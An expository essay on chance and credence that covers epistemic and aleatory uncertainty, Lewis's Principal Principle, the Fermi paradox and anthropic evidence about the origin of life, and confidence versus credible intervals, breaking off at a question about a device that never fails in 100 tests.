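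Uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty due to chance is called aleatory or aleatoric. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, gives the example of a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The uncertainty is epistemic if the program is calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi and aleatory if it is drawing on a source of random noise. Either way, a person who doesn't know the digit may be 50% confident that the program will print a 1.

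*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) applies the variance split to programs that sort things such as medical images into categories. A program's classification may be uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because the program was trained on too few examples. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same formulas.

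One coin toss can involve both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. The University of Dundee's *Example* describes a coin that may have the same face on both sides. Looking at both sides removes the epistemic uncertainty, but if the coin is normal and the toss is fair, the aleatory uncertainty about how it will land remains.

The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one counts as the chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that people normally treat a coin toss as aleatory, but that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. If Ben takes the chance to depend only on the coin's shape and the usual way of tossing it, his uncertainty is 0.25 aleatory and 0 epistemic. If he takes it to depend on the exact speed and spin of this toss, the split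 may be close to 0 aleatory and 0.25 epistemic. His total uncertainty and his credence in heads are the same in both cases.

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can conflict with the usual way of measuring it. Young's case resembles a machine with two buttons. The left button lights the lamp with chance 0.5 under either wiring, and the right button lights it with chance 0.001 or 0.999, depending on the wiring. Ana could press the left button a million times and learn nothing about the right one. One press of the right button would cut the epistemic part of her variance from 0.249 to about 0.001.

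Young's proof uses a measure from information theory instead of variance, but it supports the same conclusion, that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty about the lamp as ignorance of its chance, and to ask separately what evidence would reduce it.

### How a chance comes to be extreme

The chance that the lamp will light is near zero or one because the wiring almost determines the result, although a loose contact or a stray current might occasionally produce the other one. If the technician chose the wiring this morning by tossing a fair coin, the chance before the toss that the lamp would light on its first press was 0.5. By the time the machine reached Ana, it was 0.001 or 0.999.

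Other chances are extreme because the event is already settled. In Lewis's labyrinth, the walker's chance of success is 42% at 11:00 and 100% once she arrives. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis wrote, and he derived this from the Principal Principle. After she arrives, her arrival is part of history, and history is admissible evidence. Given that evidence, a reasonable person's credence that she arrived is 1. Under the principle, this credence must equal the chance, so the chance is also 1.

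This does not mean the chance was 1 all along. *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that evidence admissible at one time may have been inadmissible earlier. At 11:00, news of the arrival would have been information about the future. People may still say at dinner that the walker's chance was 42%, and Lewis took such remarks to refer to the chance when the walk began.

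On Lewis's account, chances change by conditionalizing on everything that happens, as a perfectly informed observer's credences would. The walker's chance at 11:00 is therefore the average of the chances she might have later, weighted by how probable each is. If her chance at 11:00 is 42%, and there is a 50% chance that a bad first half-hour will lower it to 26%, then the other possible half-hours must raise it to 58% on average.

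Suppose a friend waits outside, knows that the chance at 11:00 was 42%, and hears nothing more. At 12:05 her credence that the walker succeeded should still be 42%, but the chance is now 0 or 1. The variance she assigns to the outcome is 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.244, at both times, but it changes from entirely aleatory at 11:00 to entirely epistemic by 12:05.

In Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking someone for the probability that a coin will land heads. He then tosses it, looks at the result, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat "50–50". They are right to, since they have learned nothing about how the coin landed, but they are now uncertain about a toss that has already happened.

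Jason Konek's *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* (2016) uses a settled event to show that credences are not beliefs about chance. Amy asks the post office whether her package arrived this morning, and the receptionist answers that it probably did. This gives Amy a reason to raise her credence that it arrived. Suppose she instead concluded that there is a fairly high chance that it arrived. She knows that the chance of a past event is now 0 or 1, and a fairly high chance can't be 0, so she would have to conclude that it is 1 and become certain that the package arrived. The word "probably" doesn't justify that certainty. Konek adds that most accounts of chance assign only 0 or 1 to past events, but that Meacham rejects this.

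A chance can also be extreme because the event depends on a mathematical truth. If Fowlie's program calculates a digit of pi, the chance that it prints a 1 is effectively 0 or 1, and the digit was always fixed. The program will print the same digit if it is run twice, so her credence in two 1s should be 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the program produces independent random digits.

The mathematical case is a problem for the theory, however, because a digit of pi could not have been different. One of the two answers is therefore impossible, and on a strict reading of the axioms, a person who is 50% confident that the digit is 1 violates them. But no real person can do every calculation, so it seems reasonable to treat both answers as possible until one has calculated the digit. The argument about Ana's lamp doesn't need this allowance, because both wirings are possible.

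### Amy's package

Some philosophers think that being 50% confident of something is the same as believing that its probability is 50%. Ana's machine is a counterexample if "probability" means chance. Defenders of the view usually mean evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Buchanan and Dogramaci give an example of the difference in *Belief about Probability* (2024). Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the second toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. After the first toss, the physical probability of heads on the second is 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is 1/2 for a person who has not seen the first result.

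The Inscrutable Evidence Argument is an objection to the view that credences are beliefs about evidential probability. In Konek's version, a well-informed mathematician has told Amy that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Amy knows that a perfectly rational person with her evidence would know whether the proposition is true, and so would have credence 0 or 1 that the package arrived, but she can't tell which. It seems reasonable for her to be about 50% confident that it arrived. Yet she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 50%, because she knows that it is 0 or 1. Her credence therefore can't be a belief about evidential probability.

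In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) specifies that the package arrived if and only if the very large prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. Amy knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she divides her credence equally among the four.

This evidence is easier to interpret than it looks. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. Dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the power ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package arrived. Amy could have worked this out without new evidence, so the evidential probability was 1 even while she was 50% confident.

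Lennertz wants to keep the view that credences are thoughts about evidential probability, partly because it would explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. Thoughts should be consistent, and on this view credences that break those laws are inconsistent thoughts. Lennertz replies to the argument by saying that a thought need not be a belief. People can also accept a proposition, which means relying on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. For example, someone might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, while believing Einstein's theory is closer to the truth.

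In another example, Zelda has complicated views about tipping and keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates her table's tip. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10, although she is sure that $50 is wrong. Lennertz argues that Amy can likewise accept that the probability of delivery is 50% while knowing that it is 0% or 100%. This would explain why she would take an even bet on the package or ask a neighbour to check the porch.

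Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is a credence. If it is, Amy has a credence of 0.5 that consists in accepting something she believes to be false. If only beliefs count as credences, Amy has no such credence but acts as if she did. Lennertz leans towards the second answer because it may be rational to accept inconsistent things. Amy could accept both a 45% and a 55% probability without harm if both would lead her to call the neighbour, so consistency might not explain why acceptances should obey the laws of probability.

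The reply shows that the argument doesn't refute every version of the view, but it doesn't explain why Amy should accept one probability rather than another. Suppose a second package, like the first, arrived if and only if the prime ends in 1 or 3. Amy should then be 50% confident that both arrived. If she merely accepted a probability of 50% for each package, she would have no reason to choose 50% over 25% for both. She could also accept 50% for both, but her reason would be that she is divided between the possible digits, and that looks like an ordinary state of partial confidence. It is also hard to deny that Amy has a credence of 0.5 if credence is measured by the bets she would think fair.

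Buchanan and Dogramaci defend the view without appealing to acceptance. They describe a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that disrupts the ability to interpret the data. The meteorologist settles on 50%. In their view, the probability of rain given the data alone is near zero or one. But the meteorologist's total evidence also includes having taken the drug, and the probability of rain given all of that evidence may well be 50%.

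This works better for the meteorologist than for Amy. Buchanan and Dogramaci also hold that evidential probability matches the credence of an ideally rational thinker with the same evidence. If such a thinker can do any calculation, she would know the last digit of the prime, and learning that Amy had not worked it out would not change her credence. To get a probability of 1/2 for Amy's package, they would have to allow that an ideally rational thinker can be ignorant of some mathematics.

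### Three mistaken inferences

Ana's 50% comes from her equal credence in two wirings whose chances of light lie equally far above and below 0.5. If she had credence 0.9 in the bad wiring, her credence in light would be about 0.1, even though the lamp would still either light or not. The argument "it happens or it does not, so 50%" instead counts the possible outcomes and assumes that they are equally probable. If a lamp can glow red, glow green or stay dark, the same reasoning gives 50% to each, which adds up to 150%.

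A credence of 50% describes a person's confidence and doesn't imply that the event itself is undecided. Spiegelhalter's covered coin has already landed, and Ana's machine is already wired. Confusing the two leads to bad predictions about repeated trials. Over 1,000 tosses, Ben should expect about 500 heads. Ana's expected number of lights in 1,000 presses is also 500, but she should be almost certain that the actual number will be close to 0 or close to 1,000.

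Ana should be confident that the chance of light is near zero or one, and that two presses will give the same result, but she has no reason to be confident that a press will produce light. One way to score forecasts is by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting light as 1 and dark as 0. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If Ana forecast 0.999 without knowing the wiring, her expected score would be about 0.499, which is about twice as bad.

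The same mistake can arise when only one extreme value is being considered. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses an election model that gives a candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Someone who sees this figure should be less confident than that in a win, because the model may be wrong. If she has credence 0.9 that the model is sound, and would be 50% confident in a win if it were not, her credence in a win should be about 0.95.

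## Whether a rare event happens anywhere

With some events, people care more about whether they ever happen than about whether they happen on a particular trial. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per trial will almost certainly not happen on the next trial, but it will almost certainly happen at least once in a billion trials.

### A billion sites

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* at each of *N* sites, and what happens at one site has no effect on the others. The chance that it fails to happen at a given site is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it fails at all of them is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. So

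chance of at least one occurrence = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is very close to e^(−*p*), where e is about 2.718. The formula then becomes roughly 1 − e^(−*Np*). Here *Np* is the expected number of occurrences. With a billion sites, it gives these results:

| Chance at each site | Expected number of occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
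| 10^-9 | 1 | 63% |
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | almost exactly 100% |

All three chances are so close to zero that nobody could tell them apart by watching a single site. But the event almost certainly happens nowhere if the chance is the smallest of the three, and almost certainly happens somewhere if it is the largest. Someone who says only that the chance per site is tiny has therefore given no opinion on whether the event happens anywhere. The chance of at least one occurrence climbs from 5% to 95% as *p* rises only about sixtyfold, from 5 × 10^-11 to 3 × 10^-9.

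### Averaging too early

Suppose Ana doesn't even know the order of magnitude of *p*. She spreads her credence evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude from 10^-15 to 10^-3, so she thinks *p* is as likely to lie between 10^-15 and 10^-14 as between 10^-4 and 10^-3. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior.

Her credence in at least one occurrence should be the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* over this spread, which is about 52%. But she should doubt that the chance itself is near 52%, because it is below 5% in 39% of the spread, above 95% in 46%, and in between in only 15%. As with the lamp machine, Ana is undecided about the event but fairly confident that its chance is extreme.

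Averaging *p* first and putting the result into the formula gives the wrong answer. The average of *p* is about 3.6 × 10^-5. With a billion sites, that gives about 36,000 expected occurrences, and a chance of about 1 in 10^15,700 that there are none. Ana would go from 52% confident that the event happens somewhere to practically certain, without having learned anything.

The average chance is Ana's credence that the event happens at one particular site, and multiplying it by a billion gives the number of occurrences she should expect. But 90% of that average comes from the top order of magnitude of *p*, which holds only a twelfth of her credence. If *p* is that high, the event happens hundreds of thousands of times, which raises the expected number. The chance of at least one occurrence can't exceed 100%, however, so these high values of *p* can't make up for all the low values at which nothing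 happens.

The mistake is easiest to see when *p* has only two possible values. If *p* is either 10^-12 or 10^-6, with credence 0.5 in each, the chance of at least one occurrence is either 0.1% or almost 100%, and Ana's credence should be about 50%. Averaging first gives a *p* of 5 × 10^-7 and 500 expected occurrences, which would make her almost certain of at least one. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) uses the correct order to calculate the probability that no planet has observers. It raises 1 − *p* to the power of the number of planets, then averages. Whenever *p* is uncertain and there is more than one site, averaging first gives too high a credence in at least one occurrence.

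Averaging first would be right if each site had its own chance, drawn separately from Ana's spread, as with the two separately wired lamp machines. With a billion separate draws, some sites would almost certainly have high chances. Averaging first is an error when all the sites share one unknown chance, because it treats ignorance about that number as variation among the sites. Real planets are probably somewhere in between, since they share the laws of chemistry but differ in their conditions.

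### The Fermi question

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos about extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes largely from using single best guesses for uncertain quantities.

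Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy case in which the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Taking the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10^-44. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The expected number of civilisations is 100 either way, but the random draws produce more empty galaxies because they include cases where several factors are small together.

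The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and by the time for which a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg and colleagues first recombined other researchers' published guesses for these factors at random, and found a 30% probability that the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is below one. When they instead used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty in each factor, this probability rose to 52%, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was 38%. In this second calculation, the mean number of civilisations per galaxy was still 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

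Most of the uncertainty in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" comes from the origin of life. For the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, the paper uses a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting chance that a planet develops life averages 0.5, so someone who adopts the curve is 50% confident that a given habitable planet develops life. But the curve is so wide that this person is also almost 99% confident that the chance is either below 5% or above 95%.

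The curve's width of fifty orders of magnitude is a judgement, and the answer depends on it. The case for such a wide curve is that nobody knows how large or specific a structure chemical reactions had to produce by chance, and the time a random search takes grows exponentially with the structure's size. Moving the centre of the curve up by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect. But a chemist who had grounds to rule out extremely low rates could reasonably reject the conclusion.

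Sandberg and colleagues find that the lack of any sign of other civilisations also raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy, from 52% to somewhere between 53% and 99.6%. The probability is 53% if we assume only that astronomers have checked a thousand stars and found nothing, and 99.6% if we assume that no civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy. The evidence mostly lowers the estimates that were least certain. The median chance that life begins on a planet falls from 0.64 to 0.09 in the mildest case and to 3 × 10^-38 in the strongest, while the estimated lifetime of a civilisation hardly changes. Our failure to detect other civilisations is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

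### Waking up on an inhabited planet

The chance of life could be very small even though life happened here. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate this with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws one ball and it is white, that is some evidence that white balls are common. But suppose you were asleep while someone drew ball after ball, with instructions to wake you when a white one came up. You would wake to see a white ball however rare they were, as long as there was at least one in the urn.

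We are in the sleeper's position, because nobody can wonder about the origin of life on a planet where it never began. An astronomer from elsewhere who picked out the young Earth in advance and later found life on it would have much better evidence. The probability of her finding is *p*, so it favours a chance of 10^-6 over one of 10^-9 by 1,000 to 1. For the inhabitants of a universe with a billion habitable planets, the relevant probability is that life begins somewhere, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. That is nearly 1 if *p* is 10^-6 and 0.63 if *p* is 10^-9, which favours the higher chance by only 1.6 to 1.

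Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Goodman (2026) reach the same formula for observers in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. On their account, our existence is evidence against chances well below 1/*N*, because observers would then probably not exist, but it is almost no help in deciding which of the higher values is right.

Balbi and Lingam show that this constrains *p* only weakly. With a log-uniform prior, they calculated the value that *p* exceeds with 95% probability, given that life exists on Earth. This lower bound is 0.015 if the galaxy has 10 habitable planets, 0.000055 if it has 10,000, and 0.0000001 if it has 10 million. The bound weakens as the number of habitable planets grows because our existence is then compatible with a smaller *p*. With a prior that favours small chances, the bound stays within a factor of about five of 10^-15, the lowest value they allowed.

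The physicist Brandon Carter made the underlying argument in the 1980s. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an objection to it by Whitmire. Before life began, the Earth was indistinguishable from any other lifeless planet of its kind, so Whitmire thinks we can treat it as a representative sample and count what happened next as informative. But nobody picked the Earth before life began. We are talking about it because life began here, and if life had begun on another planet instead, its inhabitants could have made the same argument about theirs.

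The statistician Radford Neal gives a stronger reason for thinking that our existence is informative. He argues that we should use all our evidence, including every detail of our memories. The probability that someone with exactly Ana's memories exists is very small, and it grows in proportion to the number of inhabited planets. Her existence would then favour high values of *p* as strongly as the outside astronomer's discovery does. Brewer and colleagues find the consequences unacceptable. If Ana had spent her life in a jail cell and started with a log-uniform prior, she could become 99.9% confident, merely by noticing that she exists, that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They avoid this by also treating Ana as a random draw from all the observers there are, which cancels the extra support for high values of *p*. Neal's view has the merit of leaving out this imaginary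 draw, but it makes a question about chemistry surprisingly easy to answer without any chemical evidence.

Even on the more cautious view, the size of the universe matters. Suppose Ana has her original spread of credence, from 10^-15 to 10^-3, and the universe contains only a billion planets. Learning that at least one has life raises her credence that at least one more does to about 93%, because it nearly rules out values of *p* far below one in a billion. Now suppose those billion planets are one small region of a universe so large that life was bound to begin somewhere, whatever the value of *p*. Her existence then gives her no information about *p*, and her credence that life began anywhere else in the region stays at about 52%. Our situation may be closer to the second case. Kipping and Geraint Lewis (2024) point out in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that the universe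 appears to be much larger than the part we can observe, so most regions of that size could be empty.

### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, and this timing may be better evidence of how likely life is to begin than the fact that it appeared at all. Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth*, compare it to a daily lottery with an unknown chance *q* of winning. In their example, a gambler picked at random from a group who have all won at least once by the twelfth day had already won by the third. They conclude with 95% confidence that *q* is above 0.12. By similar reasoning, they put the probability of life beginning on an Earth-like planet above 13%.

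The group contains only winners, just as observers exist only on planets where life began, so an early win is limited evidence for a high *q*. If *q* is tiny, a gambler who won at all probably won only once, and that win was equally likely to fall on any of the twelve days. The probability that it came in the first three is then 3/12, or 25%, whether *q* is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If *q* is close to 1, the probability of an early win is close to 100%. An early win can therefore favour a high *q* over a tiny one by at most 4 to 1.

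The confident answer of 0.12 comes mainly from the prior. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, shows that Lineweaver and Davis had in effect spread their credence evenly over all values of *q* from 0 to 1. This seemingly neutral prior makes a value between 0.49 and 0.51 as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, and gives all values below one in a million a combined probability of only one in a million. A uniform prior on the chance of life also implies a credence of about one in a billion that a billion planets are all lifeless, before anyone has looked at any of them. If we instead spread our credence about *q* in the lottery evenly over orders of magnitude from one in a trillion to 1, the early win lowers the probability that *q* is below 0.12 only from 92% to 81%.

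Brewer accepts that life's early start is some evidence that life starts easily. But given that life began in time for us to be here, we would expect the same thing about when it began whether the expected waiting time was 10 billion years or vastly longer. So the data can't rule out that life has begun only once in the history of the universe.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, built a model that many later studies start from. They assume that once a planet becomes habitable, life has a constant chance per unit of time of beginning, at a rate λ. The probability that it has begun after a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), the at-least-one formula with moments in place of sites. They then allow for the time that evolution needs. If intelligent beings take 3.5 billion years to evolve, then the inhabitants of a planet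 4.5 billion years old must find that life began in its first billion years, however rare life is. The probability of the evidence is therefore

(1 − e^(−λ*a*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*b*)),

where *a* is the time within which life did begin, and *b* is the time within which it had to begin for us to be here now. For very large λ this is 1, and for very small λ it is *a*/*b*, so the evidence can favour fast over slow origins by at most *b*/*a*. With optimistic dates, *a* is 0.2 billion years and *b* is 3 billion, a ratio of 15. With conservative dates they are 0.8 and 0.9 billion, and the ratio is only 1.1.

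Spiegel and Turner tried three priors. A prior uniform in λ implied that life is common, and one uniform in the average waiting time 1/λ implied that it is rare, almost regardless of the data. They preferred a log-uniform prior, under which the data did affect the conclusion. With the optimistic dates and λ between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years, this prior gave a posterior probability of about 12% that λ is below one per billion years.

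They had fixed the time that evolution needs at a few assumed values. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats it as another unknown and compares two extremes, in which life begins either very quickly or very slowly relative to the Earth's history. The comparison uses a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The factor in favour of a rapid origin is at least 2.8 based on undisputed microfossils about 3.5 billion years old, and at least 8.7 based on disputed traces of carbon in crystals 4.1 billion years old. These minimums hold however quickly or slowly intelligence evolves.

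A Bayes factor of 8.7 multiplies whatever odds a person starts with, so it makes a rapid origin 8.7 times as probable as a slow one only for someone who began with even odds. That person would end up about 90% confident of a rapid origin, while someone who began at 1% would reach only 8%. The factor also falls short of 10, a common threshold for "strong" evidence. Since all very slow rates predict the same dates, we can't use it to determine whether a slow origin would mean life on one planet in a thousand or one in 10^30. Kipping adds that the analysis is about replaying the Earth's own history, and that conditions here may be unusual.

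Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the calculation after biologists estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. The factor favouring rapid abiogenesis (the origin of life from non-living matter) rose to 13. It stayed at 10 or above even assuming that an earlier civilisation arose on Earth 535 million years ago, which would have left evolution less time. Passing the threshold of 10 for "strong" evidence makes less difference than the word suggests, because someone who started with even odds would move only from 90% to 93% confidence that life starts quickly. The result also depends on a recent and possibly mistaken date, and Kipping stresses that it would not make life common if planets like the young Earth are rare.

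Brewer and colleagues have since shown that the formulas in Brewer's and Kipping's earlier papers are compatible. The papers differ in whether they count the date observers appeared as evidence or as background knowledge. Brewer and colleagues also include the weak evidence from our existence in their combined version, and still conclude that the early start of life leaves pessimistic possibilities open.

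### Is the chance near zero or near one?

Because the evidence from Earth is so limited, opinions about life elsewhere depend heavily on the prior. Kipping and Lewis think we should expect life to begin on almost all Earth-like planets or on almost none, just as an unknown chemical will probably dissolve in nearly every beaker of water or in hardly any. For life to begin on about half of the planets, the small differences between them would have to be enough to determine whether it began, which would be a coincidence.

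They support this with a model of civilisations that appear at empty sites and die out at occupied ones. Let *r* be the rate of appearance per empty site divided by the rate of extinction per occupied site. When the two processes balance, the occupied share of sites is *r*/(1 + *r*). If credence in *r* is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^-6 to 10^6, only about a fifth of it falls on values that give a share between 5% and 95%. The resulting prior for the share is a version of a U-shaped prior that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932.

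Under this model, searches for alien intelligence are unlikely to succeed. A nearly full galaxy conflicts with what astronomers see, and a nearly empty one leaves little to find, so a survey of a few thousand stars can succeed only if *r* lies in a narrow range. Kipping and Lewis don't apply this conclusion to life in general, because a galaxy full of microbes would be consistent with everything observed so far.

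One objection is that planets vary more than beakers in a laboratory. If half of them have some feature that life needs, life may begin on about half, even though each planet's chance is close to 0 or 1. Kipping and Lewis answer that, however varied the conditions are, we have no reason to expect them to fall on both sides of an unknown threshold. That is a fair point about what to expect in advance, but intermediate values do sometimes occur. About 29% of the Earth's surface is land, and *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) starts from a prior that makes such a value less likely than almost all land or almost all water. This example may be misleading too, since intelligent observers might need both land and water.

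A more serious objection is that a spread over orders of magnitude has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point affects the answer. Suppose Ana keeps 10^-3 as the highest possible chance at each of her billion sites, but changes the lowest one:

| Lowest chance allowed | Credence in at least one occurrence | Credence that the chance of at least one is between 5% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 69% | 20% |
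| 10^-15 | 52% | 15% |
| 10^-30 | 23% | 7% |
| 10^-100 | 6% | 2% |

Ana can get almost any credence below 69% by choosing how low to set the lower limit. Nothing she has observed determines where to set it, and Kipping and Lewis say that present knowledge gives no sensible lower limit. Part of their view is unaffected by this objection, because lowering the limit makes it even more probable that the chance of at least one occurrence is close to 0 or 1. But the prior can't settle how to divide credence between the two extremes.

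Kipping rejected the log-uniform prior in 2020 because it requires an arbitrary limit. He used a less extreme U-shaped prior, associated with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which needs no limit. But if this prior is applied to the chance of life on each of a billion planets, the credence that all of them are lifeless is only about 1 in 56,000, so the prior strongly favors life existing somewhere.

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, allows chances as low as 10^(-10^122). A log-uniform prior over that range would give practically no credence to any chance high enough to matter to us. Lacki therefore spreads credence evenly over roughly the logarithm of the number of orders of magnitude, which leaves enough weight on the higher chances for evidence to make a difference. Lacki proposes this prior because we don't know how many conditions must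 hold before intelligence can arise. It favours our being isolated, though Lacki warns against being confident that we are.

### A second origin of life

Finding life with a separate origin would help far more than refining the prior. Spiegel and Turner explain that our existence guaranteed that we would find life on our own planet, but not that life had begun twice in our galaxy. If we learned that life had arisen independently on Mars, for example, we would be in the position of the outside astronomer who chose a planet before looking, and it would become much less probable that the chance of life arising is very low.

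Recognising such a discovery may be difficult, because lifeless processes can produce the same signs as life. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers a survey that looks for a signal, such as a gas in a planet's atmosphere. If life produces the signal on a planet with probability *f*, and something else produces it with probability *c*, the probability of a detection is 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*). This is the at-least-one formula applied to two possible causes instead of many sites. If we know almost nothing about either number, even a long run of detections may come entirely from the lifeless cause. With widely spread priors on both, Kipping finds that a survey would need at least about 10,000 planets to be able to give strong evidence of life, while a planned space telescope may examine about 25.

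The proposed workaround is to compare two groups of planets. Life should be more common in one group than in the other, but lifeless processes should produce the signal equally often in both. A higher detection rate in one group would then point to life. With 24 planets, about 24% of the possible results would give strong evidence of life, and with 76 or more, at least half would.

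## Estimating a fixed but unknown chance from trials

An engineer can test a device a hundred times to estimate how often it fails, but astronomers estimating the chance of life know of only one inhabited planet. Frequentist and Bayesian statisticians use different methods to infer an unknown chance from such evidence, and they have argued over the difference for about a century.

### A fixed number with or without a probability

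Suppose a device has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects the others. Both schools can treat *p* as a fixed number, and they agree on how probable any result would be for a given *p*. If *p* is 0.05, for example, the probability of no failures in 100 trials is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Bayesians and frequentists disagree over whether the hypothesis "*p* is below 0.03" can have a probability. Bayesians say it can, because a person can be unsure of a fixed number. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, treat *p* as an unobservable physical propensity and give it a personal prior, which spreads a person's credence over the possible values of the device's single propensity.

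Jerzy Neyman, who invented the confidence interval, did not assign probabilities to such hypotheses. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), he gave the example of the 1,000th decimal of pi. He did not know the digit, but it was fixed, so it was not random. Likewise, the average income of Londoners in 1935 was a fixed number, so the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either 0 or 1.

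Neyman accepted that other theories of probability, on which the answer could be a fraction, were as legitimate as his own, just as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry both are. Others have been less accepting. *Bayesian Probability Theory and Quantum Mechanics* (Baez 2003) reproduces a discussion in which Saul Youssef recalls that Laplace calculated the probability that Jupiter's mass lay in a certain range. Youssef writes that a frequentist would call this "utter nonsense", since no random process is changing Jupiter's mass.

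### Two kinds of interval

To get a 95% confidence interval, Neyman told the statistician to do the experiment, calculate the interval's two limits by a rule chosen in advance, and state that the true value lies between them. Whatever the true value is, the statement will be correct in at least 95% of repetitions in the long run.

The repetitions need not involve the same problem. A statistician who uses 95% procedures to estimate a thousand different quantities should be right about roughly 950 or more of them.

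Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, used computer simulations to test two procedures for estimating a hidden maximum, each designed to give a range that contains it 90% of the time. Each of 100 simulated experiments drew ten numbers at random between zero and the maximum. The first procedure used their average and the second used the largest. If the average was 100 and the largest was 180, the first gave a range of about 154 to 286 and the second gave 180 to 227. Both were right about 90% of the time, but the second was much more precise, so the success rate alone does not measure how good a procedure is.

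A 95% credible interval is a range that a person is 95% confident contains the true value, given her prior and the data. Two people who see the same data can have different credible intervals if their priors differ.

### The lost submarine

A 95% confidence interval does not necessarily have a 95% probability of containing the true value, as a 95% credible interval does. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the example of a lost submarine.

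A 10-metre submarine has a rescue hatch exactly halfway along it. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers must use them to locate the hatch. One simple rule is to say that the hatch lies between the bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two come from opposite sides half the time. The rule is therefore a 50% confidence procedure.

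If the bubbles appear 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends of the hull, so the hatch is certainly between them. If they appear half a metre apart, they could have come from almost anywhere along the hull, and the hatch is between them only about 5% of the time. The rule is right half the time overall, but once the rescuers see how far apart the bubbles are, they should not be 50% confident in either interval.

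The misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval, including that the true value had a 95% probability of being inside it. Only about 2% recognised that none of the six followed from the interval, and more experienced people did no better.

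Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich suggested that some respondents may have had a correct reading in mind, such as that 95% of intervals produced this way contain the true value. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) reply in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that this only restates the definition and gives no information about where the value lies. An interval can also belong to more than one long run. The half-metre interval is one of all the intervals the rule produces, 50% of which contain the true value, and also one of the half-metre intervals, 5% of which do.

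### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose Ana tests a device 100 times and it never fails. How high could its chance of failing be?

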